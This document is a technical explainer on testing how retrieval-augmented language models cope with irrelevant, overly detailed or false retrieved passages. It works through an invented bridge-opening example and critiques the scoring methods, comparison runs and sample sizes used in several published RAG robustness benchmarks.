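# Testing how retrieval-augmented models handle noise, level of detail and misinformation in retrieved text

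## What the model receives and what it should do with it

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search component finds pieces of text in a collection of documents that seem relevant to a question, and a language model writes its answer with those pieces in the prompt. Patrick Lewis and colleagues introduced the method in 2020. Companies use it because the model can draw on text outside its training data, such as internal files or recent news, and because a reader can check the answer against a source. Its weakness is that, along with the evidence, search returns useless text, text that is much longer or more fragmentary than the question needs, and sometimes false text.

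An invented question makes the steps easier to follow: in what year did the Marrowby Bridge open? The true answer is 1931.

### From the documents to the prompt

Before anyone asks about the bridge, the system splits every document in the collection into passages. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes passages that are usually no more than a few hundred tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word). OpenAI's *Vector Stores*, a reference page for developers, gives a default maximum of 800 tokens, with an overlap of 400 between consecutive passages so that a sentence cut off at the end of one normally appears whole in the next.

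Cutting documents into passages can already produce the wrong level of detail. In *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, Leung, Belbahri and colleagues (2025) built a system like those companies use and sorted its errors by the step that caused them. In one case, the cut removed the sentence introducing a travel firm's online booking platform. The passage began with "the launch of this user-friendly platform", and the model replied that the documents did not specify which platform it was. In another, the passages were so broad that the model answered a question about a firm's financial safeguards from loosely related remarks on risk management, when it should have abstained. A cut can also separate a fact from the name it belongs to. One passage about typhoons referred to the Philippines only as "the country", so it scored low and never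 reached the model.

Muthyam (2026), in *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, counted how many answers are lost this way before any search takes place. With 80-token passages, no overlap and a filter that discarded very short passages, 23 of 500 questions lost their answer. With 140-token passages, 3 did.

The system then indexes the passages. A keyword index records which words occur in each passage and how rare they are in the collection; BM25 is the usual formula for scoring a match. An embedding index stores a list of numbers for each passage (384 in Muthyam's system). A separate model computes these lists so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. When the question arrives, the system computes a list for it too and scores each passage by how close the two lists are, commonly using the cosine of the angle between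 them. Many systems run both searches and merge the results, since keyword search finds exact names and embedding search finds a page that uses "inaugurated" where the question uses "open".

Neither score measures whether a passage answers the question or whether it is true. A passage about the opening of another bridge matches well on both. Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Oriented Information Retrieval*, describe such near misses as the typical noise that a search component adds even when the collection is clean. Falsehoods usually come from the collection itself, and the paper lists outdated pages, machine-written text and deliberately planted claims as sources. A page with the wrong year for the Marrowby Bridge matches the question just as well as a page with the right one. Splitting can also make a true sentence false by separating it from the date or condition under which it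 held.

The system then ranks the candidates, often with a reranker (a second model that reads the question and a passage together), and keeps the k highest-ranked passages, called the top-k. k is usually fixed, so if it is ten and the collection has only two useful passages, the other eight passages kept are noise. According to its documentation, OpenAI's file-search tool returns up to 20 passages by default, with a minimum score of 0, so a weak match alone does not exclude a passage. At 800 tokens each, that is up to 16,000 tokens of text for a four-digit answer. Ranking can also remove evidence. In one of Leung and colleagues' examples, the search found the passage containing a defendant's sentence, but the reranker placed it below the cut-off, and the model answered that the context did not mention the sentence.

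Finally, the system builds the prompt from the passages, the question and an instruction. Muthyam instructed the model to answer briefly from the context alone and to reply NOT_FOUND if the answer was absent. If the passages don't all fit, the system leaves some out at this point. The model generates its answer from the whole prompt and what it learned in training. Usually, nothing in the prompt marks which passage to trust.

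### Five passages about a bridge

Suppose that the search component returns five passages for the question about the Marrowby Bridge.

| Passage | What it contains | What the model should do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Council record (gold passage) | The Marrowby Bridge opened to traffic in May 1931 | Take the year from it |
| Card-game page (unrelated) | How to open the bidding in the game of bridge | Ignore it |
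| Page on the Hallin Bridge (distractor) | The Hallin Bridge, a few miles downstream, opened in 1954 | Recognise that it concerns another bridge, and leave 1954 out |
| Town history (long) | Some 600 words on Marrowby, with a design contest in 1926, the start of work in 1928, the opening in 1931 and a widening in 1967 | Find the opening among the other dates, and leave the rest of the history out |
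| Travel page (misinformation) | The Marrowby Bridge opened in 1913 | Keep 1913 from becoming the answer; the record and the history agree on 1931 |

The model should answer "1931" and add little else. The card-game page is included because it shares the words "bridge" and "open" with the question, and a good deal of unrelated text gets into real prompts the same way. Strictly, the town history is also a gold passage, since it contains the evidence, but it is hard because it is long and mentions three other years.

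The right behaviour also depends on which passages are retrieved together. If the model receives only the card-game page and the Hallin Bridge page, it should abstain. If the travel page is the only passage that mentions the Marrowby Bridge, nothing in the retrieved text reveals the error, so the test writer has to decide beforehand what counts as a good response.

### What robustness means

The survey *Trustworthiness in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2024, revised 2026) defines robustness in RAG as a model's ability to extract and use relevant knowledge consistently when the retrieved material varies, then divides it into separate properties.

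For signal-to-noise ratio, the model receives a mixture of relevant and irrelevant information and should distinguish the two, prioritize what is relevant and filter out the rest. The card-game page and the Hallin Bridge page both test this, but the Hallin Bridge page is the harder test because a model that ignores the card-game page may still answer 1954.

Granularity is the level of detail. The model should combine fine details with broader context from the passages and match its answer to the level of detail the question requires. If the question is when Marrowby got its bridge, the model has to find one year in 600 words of town history and then reply with only that year. It can fail at either step. If the question is how Marrowby came to have a bridge, the model should draw mainly on the history, and "1931" alone would be an inadequate answer.

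The model should detect misinformation in the passages and exclude it from the response. A test that looks only at answers cannot confirm detection, because a model may reply "1931" just because the council record stood at the top of the prompt, without comparing it with the travel page. Excluding misinformation should mean not presenting the false claim as true. The reply "1931, although one travel page gives 1913" meets this requirement because it mentions the false year without asserting it, and many readers would prefer it to the bare answer. A scorer that merely searches the answer for "1913" would wrongly mark this reply as a failure.

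Zhou and colleagues say there are three dimensions but list four. The remaining one is order, meaning that performance should not depend on the sequence of the passages. Any test of the other properties should account for order because it can distort the results. If the tester always puts the travel page last, the score for resisting misinformation partly measures how the model handles the last position.

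These descriptions of abilities include no measure or threshold. In the paper's own benchmark, the robustness score covers only noise, and the test with false passages falls under factuality instead. A high robustness score there is therefore no evidence of how well a model handles misinformation or level of detail.

A rival definition, from *Evaluating the Retrieval Robustness of Large Language Models* (Cao, Radhakrishnan and colleagues, 2025), is based on outcomes. A model is robust if it does at least as well with retrieved passages as without them, if adding passages never makes it worse, and if their order makes no difference. This is easier to measure, and Cao and colleagues measured it on passages returned by ordinary search, with none planted. All eleven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored above 75 per cent on each of the three conditions, though robustness was much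 lower on customer-support questions that called for long answers. But a model can meet all three conditions and still be useless, for example if it always answers "1954", whatever passages it receives. Cao and colleagues acknowledge this and add a combined score that multiplies robustness by accuracy. Their definition also doesn't cover the level of detail, except where the scoring of the answers happens to reflect it.

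### Did the evidence arrive?

Suppose the system answers 1954. The search component may have missed both the council record and the town history, leaving the model to use the only opening year in the prompt. Or the record may have been in the prompt, and the model gave the opening year of a different bridge. The user sees the same wrong answer either way, but fixing the first failure means changing the splitting, the index or the ranking, while fixing the second means changing the model or its instructions.

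*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) offers a simple rule for telling the cases apart using two scores. Context recall measures whether the retrieved passages contain the information needed for the answer, and faithfulness measures whether they support the model's answer. If context recall is low, the search component failed, regardless of faithfulness. If context recall is adequate but faithfulness is low, the model failed. If both are adequate but the answer is still marked wrong, the rule attributes the error to the reference answer or the judge, and a person reviews the case. The rule identified the correct cause in 91 per cent of 600 simulated wrong answers, each with a cause planted by the designers. This result doesn't establish how well the rule works on a live system, where causes mix.

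The rule works for noise. If the council record is in the prompt and the model answers that the Marrowby Bridge opened in 1954, nothing in the prompt supports that answer, so faithfulness is low and the model is at fault. The rule fails for misinformation. If the model answers 1913, context recall is adequate because the council record was retrieved, and a lenient faithfulness check passes because the travel page supports 1913. Following the rule would then mean suspecting the reference answer and the judge, although both are correct. A test with false passages therefore needs to record which passage the answer came from.

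*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) draws the same distinction without needing the correct answer. It counts the context as sufficient if the information in it supports a plausible answer to the question. The ideal model answers correctly when the context and its own memory are together enough, and otherwise abstains. The definition deliberately allows the plausible answer to be wrong, so the travel page alone would be sufficient context for the question about the bridge. Contradictory context counts as insufficient unless it also contains a way to resolve the contradiction, which makes the full set of five passages a borderline case. A tester can conclude from the label only that the model had something to answer from.

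A model can also answer correctly without receiving the evidence it needs. Joren and colleagues found that strong models from 2024 answered 35 to 62 per cent of questions correctly when the context was insufficient, and they attribute most of this to model memory. Memory can therefore hide a search failure. Asking about an invented bridge avoids this problem, because no model has memorised facts about it.

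Muthyam recorded each stage separately and found that most of the loss came after the evidence had been found. With five passages per question, the search reached the right source paragraph for 83 per cent of questions and the assembled prompt contained the answer text for 80 per cent, but only 37 per cent of the answers matched exactly. However, the model was small, exact matching is strict, and a limit of 512 tokens may have cut off some prompts. *MemTrace* (2026), which studies long-term memory in AI systems rather than document search, found a similar pattern. Of 300 hard cases, a simple retriever missed the evidence in 21, while in 220 it reached the evidence and the system still failed. These proportions are a poor guide to ordinary use because the cases were selected for being hard.

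Systems that search several times blur the distinction. Asked who was mayor of Marrowby when the bridge opened, such a system may get the wrong year, 1913, from its first search and then look up who was mayor in 1913. The second search works correctly, but on a wrong input. In *When Failures Propagate*, Pothuru, Setty and Vidra (2026) planted faults at known steps of three-step questions to test whether the record of a run can be used to locate the fault. One method, based on how well the retrieved text covered the needed evidence, identified the faulty step 91 per cent of the time when it was the first, and never when it was the second or third. The 91 per cent is not good evidence that the method can locate faults, because it named the first step in 96 per cent of all failures.

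### The model's part and the system's part

Zhou and colleagues describe all their properties as abilities of the language model. This description fits the handling of noise best. The search component determines how much noise is retrieved, but once the passages are in the prompt, only the model can choose the council record over the page on the Hallin Bridge.

The level of detail in an answer depends on both document splitting and the model. Splitting determines whether the model receives the bridge's opening year in a short record, in a long history or in a fragment that doesn't name the bridge. The model then controls how much of that text goes into the answer.

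Keeping misinformation out depends on the whole system. A model can reject 1913 only by comparing it with another passage, its own memory or information about the source. If the search returns only the travel page, and the training data had nothing on Marrowby, the model cannot detect the error, however well it reads. The people who run the system can help by keeping doubtful pages out of the collection, storing the publisher and date with each passage, or searching for a second source.

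Dai and colleagues go further and argue that the search stage should be responsible for filtering in general, because relying on the model alone is risky. Their case is weaker than they claim for ordinary noise, because their experiment used Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, and the newer models that Cao and colleagues tested coped fairly well with results from real search engines. But their argument about misinformation does not depend on how strong the model is, since a better model given only the travel page still has no grounds for answering 1931.

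Anyone judging a claim of robustness should ask whether the tester supplied the passages or let the search component find them, because a vendor's scores on fixed passages are evidence about the model but not about the search component it will be used with.

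## Choosing the comparison runs and the score

If a RAG system answers 60 per cent of the test questions correctly, some of those answers may have come from the model's memory, and better passages might have raised the score. To measure both effects, the tester asks the same questions several times and changes only the passages.

### The runs and the differences between them

A full test has four runs. In the closed-book run the model receives no passages, and in the gold-only run it receives only the passages that contain the evidence. In the third run it receives whatever the search component returns. For the fourth, the tester alters the passages, for example by adding noise passages or changing a date. *Assessing "Implicit" Retrieval Robustness of Large Language Models* (2024) used a shorter version, with no passages, gold passages and distracting ones.

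The gain in accuracy from the closed-book run to the gold-only run shows how well the model uses good evidence. The gap between gold-only and ordinary search results shows how much accuracy the model loses to imperfect search, but it doesn't separate the effects of evidence the search missed from those of noise it added. If the model does no better with ordinary search results than in the closed-book run, retrieval isn't improving accuracy on questions like these. The altered run measures the effect of the alteration, as long as nothing else differs from its comparison run.

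That condition is easy to break. When Muthyam increased the share of retrieved passages replaced with random ones from 10 to 30 per cent, the mean F1 score (a measure of word overlap, defined below) fell from 0.548 to 0.442. But the random passages also pushed out evidence, and the proportion of questions with a gold passage still in the top-k fell from 71 to 56 per cent. That is a relative fall of 21 per cent, compared with 19 per cent for F1, so missing evidence could explain the whole loss. To measure distraction, the tester has to keep the gold passages in the prompt and add noise alongside them.

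With Muthyam's NOT_FOUND instruction, a closed-book run would produce only NOT_FOUND, even when the model knew the answer. The closed-book run therefore needs a different instruction, while the runs with passages should all use the same one.

### Answers gained and answers destroyed

If passages supply ten right answers and ruin ten others, accuracy stays the same. To see both effects, the tester can use the closed-book run to sort questions into those the model already answers correctly (known) and those it doesn't (unknown). Gains from the passages can appear only in the unknown group, and losses only in the known group.

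*Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (Pandey, 2026) applied this split to four models with between 360 million and 7 billion parameters. Half of the 1,000 questions came from Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches, and half from HotpotQA, whose questions combine facts from more than one Wikipedia article. The collection held 500,000 passages of 100 words each, about 2 per cent of English Wikipedia. Pandey compared a closed-book run, runs with ordinary search, and an "oracle" condition in which a passage containing the answer text always came first. The main results cover the 756 questions for which such a passage existed.

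| Model size | Unknown questions answered correctly: embedding search | Unknown questions answered correctly: oracle | Known answers destroyed: embedding search | Known answers destroyed: oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 4.6% | 10.0% | 64.0% | 57.0% |
| 3 billion | 6.2% | 12.8% | 53.6% | 45.6% |
| 7 billion | 8.0% | 14.6% | 51.2% | 41.6% |

Pandey calculated the net effect by weighting each rate by the size of its group. The 7-billion-parameter model knew 18.5 per cent of the answers, so the change with embedding search was 0.815 × 8.0 − 0.185 × 51.2, or about −3 points. With oracle passages it was +4.2 points. However, the weights seem to describe all 1,000 questions, while the rates come from the 756. The published rates and intervals fit 166 known and 590 unknown questions, which makes the known share 22 per cent. With that share, the net effect is about −5 points for embedding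 search and +2 points for oracle passages, so the signs stay the same but even oracle passages help this model very little.

Pandey concludes that the main limit on small models is their inability to use passages. The experiment supports this for the models tested, but the size of the effect is less certain. Pandey counted an answer as correct only if it matched the reference exactly, so a sentence saying the Eiffel Tower was built between 1887 and 1889 was marked wrong because the reference was "1889". Accepting such answers would raise the 7-billion-parameter model's oracle score on unknown questions from 14.6 to about 21 per cent. Exact matching probably also inflates the count of destroyed answers, since a model given passages may turn a bare "1889" into a sentence. An oracle passage may also mention the answer only in passing, and one passage is often too little for a HotpotQA question.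 In those cases a refusal, the second most common failure of the 7-billion-parameter model, may be the right response.

Pandey's claim that the presence of passages does the damage, whatever their quality, has weaker support. For the 1.5- and 3-billion-parameter models, ordinary passages destroyed more answers than oracle passages did, by 7 and 8 points. Pandey relies on these differences not being statistically significant, but the known groups (about 86 and 125 questions) were too small to rule out a real difference of that size.

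Sorting by a single closed-book run adds a bias, because some answers in the known group were correct by luck, and a few would have been wrong on a second attempt even without passages. A tester can estimate how many by repeating the closed-book run with slightly different wording.

Zeng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RARE*, build the split into the score. If the model can answer a question closed-book, it must also answer correctly with any passages, including irrelevant and incorrect ones. If it can't, it must answer correctly when the passages contain the answer and otherwise state that the information is missing. Each response scores 1 if it follows the rule and 0 if not, and robustness to altered passages is the average:

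document robustness = (responses that follow the rule) ÷ (altered versions of the passages tested)

This score gives credit for abstaining, which exact matching counts as an error. It also requires the model to keep its memorized answer when a retrieved passage contradicts it. This is fair only because the test writer knows the memorized answer is correct, which is information the model doesn't have.

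### The scoring formulas

Exact match gives an answer 1 if it is identical to the reference, usually after the scorer has removed capitals, articles and punctuation, and 0 otherwise. F1 gives partial credit for shared words:

precision = shared words ÷ words in the answer

recall = shared words ÷ words in the reference

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose that the reference for the Marrowby Bridge is "May 1931". The answer "It opened in May 1931" shares two of its five words with the reference, so precision is 0.4, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.57. The answer "May 1913" shares one word of two and has an F1 of 0.5. F1 is therefore a poor score for tests of misinformation, because it barely separates a correct sentence from the false date on the travel page. *Assessing "Implicit" Retrieval Robustness of Large Language Models* used recall alone, which gives the correct sentence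 full marks. But recall doesn't penalise extra words, so an answer that listed every date in the town history would also get full marks, unless the instruction limits the length (the paper's prompt limited answers to fewer than ten words).

Each of these formulas scores one run. Comparing two runs requires another formula, and the choice changes the result a good deal. Suppose a model answers 30 of 50 questions correctly with clean passages. When the tester corrupts the passages, 6 of the correct answers become wrong and 3 of the wrong answers become correct, which leaves 27 correct.

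| Score | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Drop in points | 100 × (correct when clean − correct when corrupted) ÷ all questions | 6 points |
| Relative drop | (correct when clean − correct when corrupted) ÷ correct when clean | 10% |
| Misled rate | correct answers that turned wrong ÷ correct when clean | 20% |
| Share of questions unharmed | 1 − correct answers that turned wrong ÷ all questions | 88% |

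A vendor could truthfully report any of the four. The drop in points shows how many more users would get a wrong answer. The relative drop adjusts for the starting level, so a fall from 20 to 10 per cent counts as 50 per cent and a fall from 90 to 80 per cent counts as 11. Both let gains offset losses, which is a fault when testing misinformation because three lucky corrections don't make up for six users misled by a false passage. The misled rate avoids this fault by excluding gains.

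The share of questions unharmed is close to what Cao and colleagues call the no-degradation rate, except that they compare answers with passages against closed-book answers:

no-degradation rate = (cases where the score with passages ≥ the closed-book score) ÷ (all cases)

A case is one question with one number of passages in one order. Cao and colleagues tested 1,891 questions with six numbers of passages, from 5 to 100, in three orders. They count how often the score with a given number of passages is at least as high as the scores with every smaller number. To measure the effect of order, they subtract twice the standard deviation of the scores across the three orders from 1, so a model gets 1 if order doesn't affect its scores.

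The no-degradation rate favours models that know little, because a question that the model gets wrong closed-book can't get worse. In Pandey's experiment, the smallest model knew 11 of the 756 answers and lost all of them when embedding search supplied passages. It answered nothing correctly, yet its no-degradation rate would be 98.5 per cent. The 7-billion-parameter model, which is far more useful, would get about 89 per cent. Cao and colleagues' combined score corrects for this by multiplying accuracy by the geometric mean of the three robustness scores. When only the no-degradation rate is reported, it is worth asking for the closed-book accuracy too.

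These scores are also stricter on long answers. A short answer is marked right or wrong, but Cao and colleagues scored each customer-support answer by the share of the reference answer's two-word sequences it contained, and counted even a slight fall in that share as degradation. Some of the weakness they found on long answers may therefore be ordinary variation in wording. Wording doesn't explain all of it, because when they had language models check the answers to 50 of the questions for the facts covered, the tested models still passed the passage-number test only about 47 per cent of the time.

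### What TRC Bench's noise test can show

Results on TRC Bench, the benchmark that accompanies the survey by Zhou and colleagues, depend heavily on the choice of comparison runs and score. Its noise test uses 50 HotpotQA questions, each with two gold passages. The model answers each question once with 3 passages and once with 10. Both sets include the gold passages, so the number of noise passages rises from one to eight. The robustness score is the change in F1 between the two runs. Across 19 models, it ranges from −13.4 per cent for Qwen3.5-4B-base to +5.4 per cent for GPT-5.4-mini.

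Zhou and colleagues don't state whether these are relative changes or points. Only this column of the table has percentage signs, which suggests relative changes but doesn't prove it. For a model that started at an F1 of 0.60, a relative change of −13.4 per cent would lower the score to 0.52, while a loss of 13.4 points would lower it to 0.47. The paper plots the two F1 scores for each model, and those are safer to use because they avoid the ambiguity.

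Those scores are also needed because the percentage change alone can make a weak model look more robust than a strong one. Ministral3-8B-base, a small open model that has not been trained to follow instructions, shows a change of +2.55 per cent, while Claude Opus 4.6 shows −3.2 per cent. But when the benchmark asked models to cite the passages behind their answers, Ministral scored 11.4 out of 100 for citation quality, against 95.9 for Opus. In the test with false passages, it scored 0 against 72.

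A weak model's score can hold steady as noise increases for several reasons. If the model already fails with one noise passage, its score can't fall much further with eight. A model that ignores the passages and answers from memory won't change either, and HotpotQA dates from 2018, so its questions and the Wikipedia articles behind them may well be in the training data. Long, rambling answers can also share about the same few words with the reference answer in both runs. TRC Bench can't separate these explanations from real robustness because its noise test has no closed-book run and no gold-only run, since even the easier condition includes a noise passage.

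### How many questions are enough

With 50 questions, chance alone can produce changes of several points. Both runs use the same questions, so only the questions whose result changed carry information about the drop. If b answers turn wrong and c turn right out of n questions, the drop is (b − c) ÷ n, and its standard error, the typical size of the chance error, is

standard error = √[(b + c)/n − ((b − c)/n)²] ÷ √n

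In the example above, b is 6, c is 3 and n is 50. The expression under the first root is 0.18 − 0.0036, the root is 0.42, and dividing by √50 gives 0.059. The score therefore drops by 6 points, with a standard error of 5.9. A 95 per cent interval runs from a loss of about 18 points to a gain of about 6, so the test can't establish that the corrupted passages did any harm. McNemar's test, which Pandey used, compares the two kinds of change, here six against three. Nine tosses of a fair coin split at least that unevenly about half the time.

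*RAGStress* (2026), a test of damaged document collections, uses 700 questions. At the same rates, that many questions would give 84 lost answers and 42 gained, the standard error would fall to 1.6 points, and the interval would run from about 3 to 9 points. An 80% chance of detecting a real drop of 6 points requires about 385 questions if answers change as often as they do here.

These figures depend on comparing the runs question by question. A reader who has only the two accuracies, 60 and 54 per cent, has to treat the runs as separate samples, which gives a standard error of 9.9 points. A report should therefore give the numbers of answers lost and gained as well as the totals.

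The calculation applies only roughly to TRC Bench, because F1 gives partial credit and the units are uncertain. But if each of its changes had an error of about 5.9 points, and the errors were independent, 19 models with no real change would typically spread over about 22 points by chance, which is more than the published spread of 18.8. All five Qwen models fell by 8 per cent or more. That may be a real weakness, although related models answering the same 50 questions are likely to make similar mistakes. The differences between the other models are too small to guide a purchase or to support Zhou and colleagues' conclusion that training a model to follow instructions makes it more robust. In two of the three Ministral pairs, the version without that training was more robust.

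### Matching the words or grading with a model

Adding more questions won't correct a biased scorer. Exact match is quick to run and consistent, but it marks correct answers wrong if their form differs from the reference. A common, looser method accepts any answer that contains the reference text. It correctly accepts "It opened in May 1931", but it also wrongly accepts "not in May 1931, as the council claims, but in 1913".

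A language model used as a grader can recognise both the correct paraphrase and the false claim. For short answers, Cao and colleagues accepted any answer that contained the reference and sent the rest to three models from different companies, GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, which decided by majority vote. Pairs of graders agreed on 91.8 per cent of answers on average. Fleiss's kappa, which discounts the agreement expected by chance and is 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.83.

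This agreement is high, but three graders can share a mistake, so it doesn't show that their grades were accurate. Because of the order of the steps, the graders also never saw an answer that contained the reference answer while denying it. That matters little for ordinary search results, but in a test with planted falsehoods the model may well discuss both dates, so the graders should see every answer.

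For long answers, the choice of scorer can change which model looks most robust. Cao and colleagues compared their word-sequence score with grading by facts on the 50 customer-support questions. The correlation between the two model rankings (1 means the same order) was 0.79, 0.59 and 0.45 for the three robustness measures. Some of the disagreement is chance because there were so few questions, but a ranking that depends this much on the scorer is a poor basis for choosing between models with similar scores.

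Grading errors also distort the comparison between runs. Suppose a grader misjudges a random 5 per cent of both correct and incorrect answers, and a model with 60 per cent accuracy gives equivalent answers in both runs but words them differently. The measured misled rate would still be about 8 per cent, although nothing had misled the model. These errors also make a real drop in accuracy look smaller, by about a tenth in this example.

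The practical way to grade short factual answers is to accept exact matches automatically, send the rest to a grader from a different company than the model under test, and have a person read every answer whose verdict changed between the runs. In the 50-question example, that means reading nine pairs of answers. The person should also read a sample of the answers whose verdicts did not change, because if the grader wrongly accepts "1913" in the corrupted run, that failure will not be counted.

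## Testing whether the model picks out the relevant passages

Noise tests measure different things depending on the text the tester adds. Random text, text on the right topic and text with a plausible wrong answer affect models differently. Researchers have called all three "noise", and have variously reported that noise harms models, makes little difference or helps.

### Building the noise

Random text is the easiest kind of noise to produce. In *The Power of Noise*, Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2024) drew passages at random from the 21 million in their copy of Wikipedia, and also tried Reddit posts and strings of random words. Ignoring random text is an easy test for a model, because search components rarely return text so unrelated to the question.

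To get harder noise, the tester runs the search, discards every result that contains the answer and keeps the highest-ranked of the rest. Cuconasu and colleagues did this with Wikipedia. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2023) did something similar with web pages in *Benchmarking Large Language Models in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. They collected ten pages per question through Google, split them into pieces of up to 300 tokens, kept the 30 closest to the question and sorted those by whether they contained the answer.

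A person should check this sorting. A page saying that the Marrowby Bridge opened in the same year as the Empire State Building gives the answer without containing "1931", so a search for the text of the answer would label it as noise. Such a search can also label irrelevant passages as relevant. Muthyam points out that short answers such as "South" or "5,000" appear in many unrelated passages, and therefore counted a retrieved passage as a hit only if it came from the paragraph the question was written about.

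A distractor takes more work to write, because a passage on the topic can mislead a model only if it contains something that looks like an answer. A page about Marrowby's bus routes has no opening year in it, so it would not work. The tester keeps the kind of answer the question asks for and changes one detail, such as the bridge (the Hallin Bridge opened in 1954) or the event (work on the Marrowby Bridge started in 1928). Chen and colleagues found natural examples among the errors of ChatGLM2-6B, a small open model. Asked for Tesla's revenue in the first quarter of 2022, which was $18.76 billion, it gave $16.86 billion, the revenue from cars alone. Asked for the name of Apple's headset, it gave "Apple Reality Pro", from a page of pre-launch speculation. The distractor must be true, since a page that gave 1954 as the Marrowby Bridge's opening year would be misinformation, which belongs in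 a different test.

A tester can check whether a distractor works by giving it to a model without the gold passage. If the model abstains, the passage hasn't drawn it to a wrong answer. Chen and colleagues ran this check on whole sets of five noise passages. ChatGPT, the best of their six models, declined to answer only 45 per cent of the English questions, even counting refusals it phrased in its own words. ChatGLM2-6B replied that Germany had won the most medals at the 2022 Winter Olympics, using a passage about the 2018 games.

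Keeping only the distractors that fooled the model under test will make that model look worse than it is, so it is better to select them with a different model. This should work reasonably well, because distraction seems to carry over between models. *The Powerless Noise* (Mazuryk, Dolmans and colleagues, 2026) reports that Amiraz and colleagues measured how strongly irrelevant passages distract models and found the effects consistent across models.

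### Counting signal and noise

The signal-to-noise ratio is the amount of useful text divided by the amount of useless text. In the bridge example, the travel page is best left out because its false year would confuse the count. Suppose the council record has 50 tokens, the card-game page 250, the Hallin Bridge page 100 and the town history 800, and the record and the history each state the opening year in a 20-token sentence.

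| What the tester counts | Useful | Useless | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages | 2 | 2 | 1.0 |
| Tokens in whole passages | 850 | 350 | 2.4 |
| Tokens in the sentences that give the year | 40 | 1,160 | 0.03 |

The same prompt is therefore mostly signal or almost entirely noise, depending on whether the rest of the town history counts as useful. A ratio means little unless the tester states the unit. The third count is the closest to the task the model has to do.

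Even a carefully defined ratio doesn't measure how hard it is to pick out the relevant passage. Suppose two prompts each contain the council record and one other passage of 100 tokens. The other passage is an extract from the card-game page in the first prompt and the page on the Hallin Bridge in the second. Both prompts have a ratio of 1 by passages and 0.5 by tokens, but the first contains only one year, while the second contains both 1931 and 1954.

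Cuconasu and colleagues measured how large this difference can be. They gave Llama 2 7B one gold passage and ten others of about 100 words each. The model answered 55.8 per cent of the questions correctly when the ten other passages were random, and 37.2 per cent when they were on the topic.

### Noise that replaces evidence

Chen and colleagues published an early noise test as part of RGB, the Retrieval-Augmented Generation Benchmark. They used ChatGPT to write 300 English and 300 Chinese questions from recent news, so that models could not answer from memory. The model received five passages with each question. Chen and colleagues measured accuracy on the English questions as they raised the noise from 0 to 80 per cent by replacing passages that contained the answer with passages on the same topic that did not.

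| Passages with the answer, out of five | ChatGPT | ChatGLM2-6B |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 96.3% | 91.3% |
| 4 | 94.7% | 89.7% |
| 3 | 94.0% | 83.0% |
| 2 | 90.0% | 77.3% |
| 1 | 76.0% | 57.3% |

Most of the loss comes in the last step, when the number of passages with the answer falls from two to one. Chen and colleagues attribute the loss to noise, and their error cases show that noise did mislead models. But losing duplicate evidence could produce a similar curve. ChatGPT failed on 24 per cent of the questions when one passage contained the answer. If a second such passage failed independently, both would fail on about 6 per cent (0.24 × 0.24), and accuracy with two passages would be 94 per cent. That 18-point gap is larger than the one Chen and colleagues observed, and it arises without any distraction. Real failures aren't independent, so the share of the loss caused by losing duplicates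 is somewhere between none and all of it, and RGB has no run that could measure it.

Questions that needed two facts, such as the most valuable players of two Super Bowls, were even harder. ChatGPT's accuracy on the English ones fell from 55 per cent without noise to 34 per cent at 40 per cent noise. The same level of noise lowered its accuracy on the simpler questions by only about two points.

Researchers still use RGB. *Towards Robust Retrieval-Augmented Generation Based on Knowledge Graph* (2026) chose it for its controlled noise. One of the study's prompts includes an instruction to ignore irrelevant information, so scores obtained with that prompt depend on both the model and the instruction. RGB's questions are based on news from 2022 and 2023, which is probably in the training data of current models, so anyone who runs RGB today should include a closed-book run.

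### When random text seemed to help

Cuconasu and colleagues kept the gold passage in the prompt and added other passages alongside it, which avoids RGB's problem with lost evidence. They tested four models of up to 7 billion parameters each on 10,000 questions from Natural Questions. They instructed the models to extract an answer of at most five tokens, or to reply NO-RES if no passage contained one, and cut off every output at 15 tokens.

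With the gold passage next to the question, adding one on-topic passage lowered Llama 2's accuracy from 56.4 to 42.8 per cent. Adding one random passage instead lowered it to 48.6 per cent, but accuracy rose to 55.8 per cent with ten random passages and 58.6 per cent with 14. Another model, MPT, improved from 21.5 to 29.3 per cent with four random passages, while Falcon's accuracy fell.

The paper became known for a larger figure, a gain of up to 35 per cent, from a different experiment. In that experiment, Llama 2 received four passages from an ordinary search, and its accuracy rose from 18.7 to 25.3 per cent when 15 random passages were added before them. This is a gain of 6.6 percentage points from a low base. Cuconasu and colleagues concluded that a system should retrieve a few passages and fill the remaining space with random ones. They suggested this might work because a model's attention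 can become too concentrated and extra text spreads it out.

Mazuryk and colleagues repeated the experiments and got nearly the same numbers. They then revised the prompt, using the chat format each model had been trained on, allowing 100 tokens of output, and removing both the five-token limit and the NO-RES option. The table gives accuracy with the gold passage alone and with 14 random passages before it.

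| Model | Original prompt: gold only | Original prompt: 14 random added | Revised prompt: gold only | Revised prompt: 14 random added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 60.9% | 61.0% | 81.3% | 78.9% |
| Llama 3 | 14.6% | 67.9% | 87.0% | 85.1% |
| Mistral | 75.9% | 72.4% | 85.7% | 84.4% |
| Falcon 3 | 71.3% | 68.6% | 85.7% | 83.2% |
| Qwen2.5 | 59.6% | 52.3% | 87.1% | 86.8% |

Under the original short prompt, adding random text appeared to raise Llama 3's accuracy by 53 points. But Mazuryk and colleagues read the outputs and found that 73.6 per cent were placeholder text, such as a row of underscores followed by a copy of the length instruction. The short prompt had triggered a formatting failure, which the random text suppressed. With the revised prompt, four of the five models were most accurate with the gold passage alone. The fifth, Qwen2.5, scored almost the same with the gold passage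 alone (87.06 per cent) as with ten random passages added (87.08 per cent).

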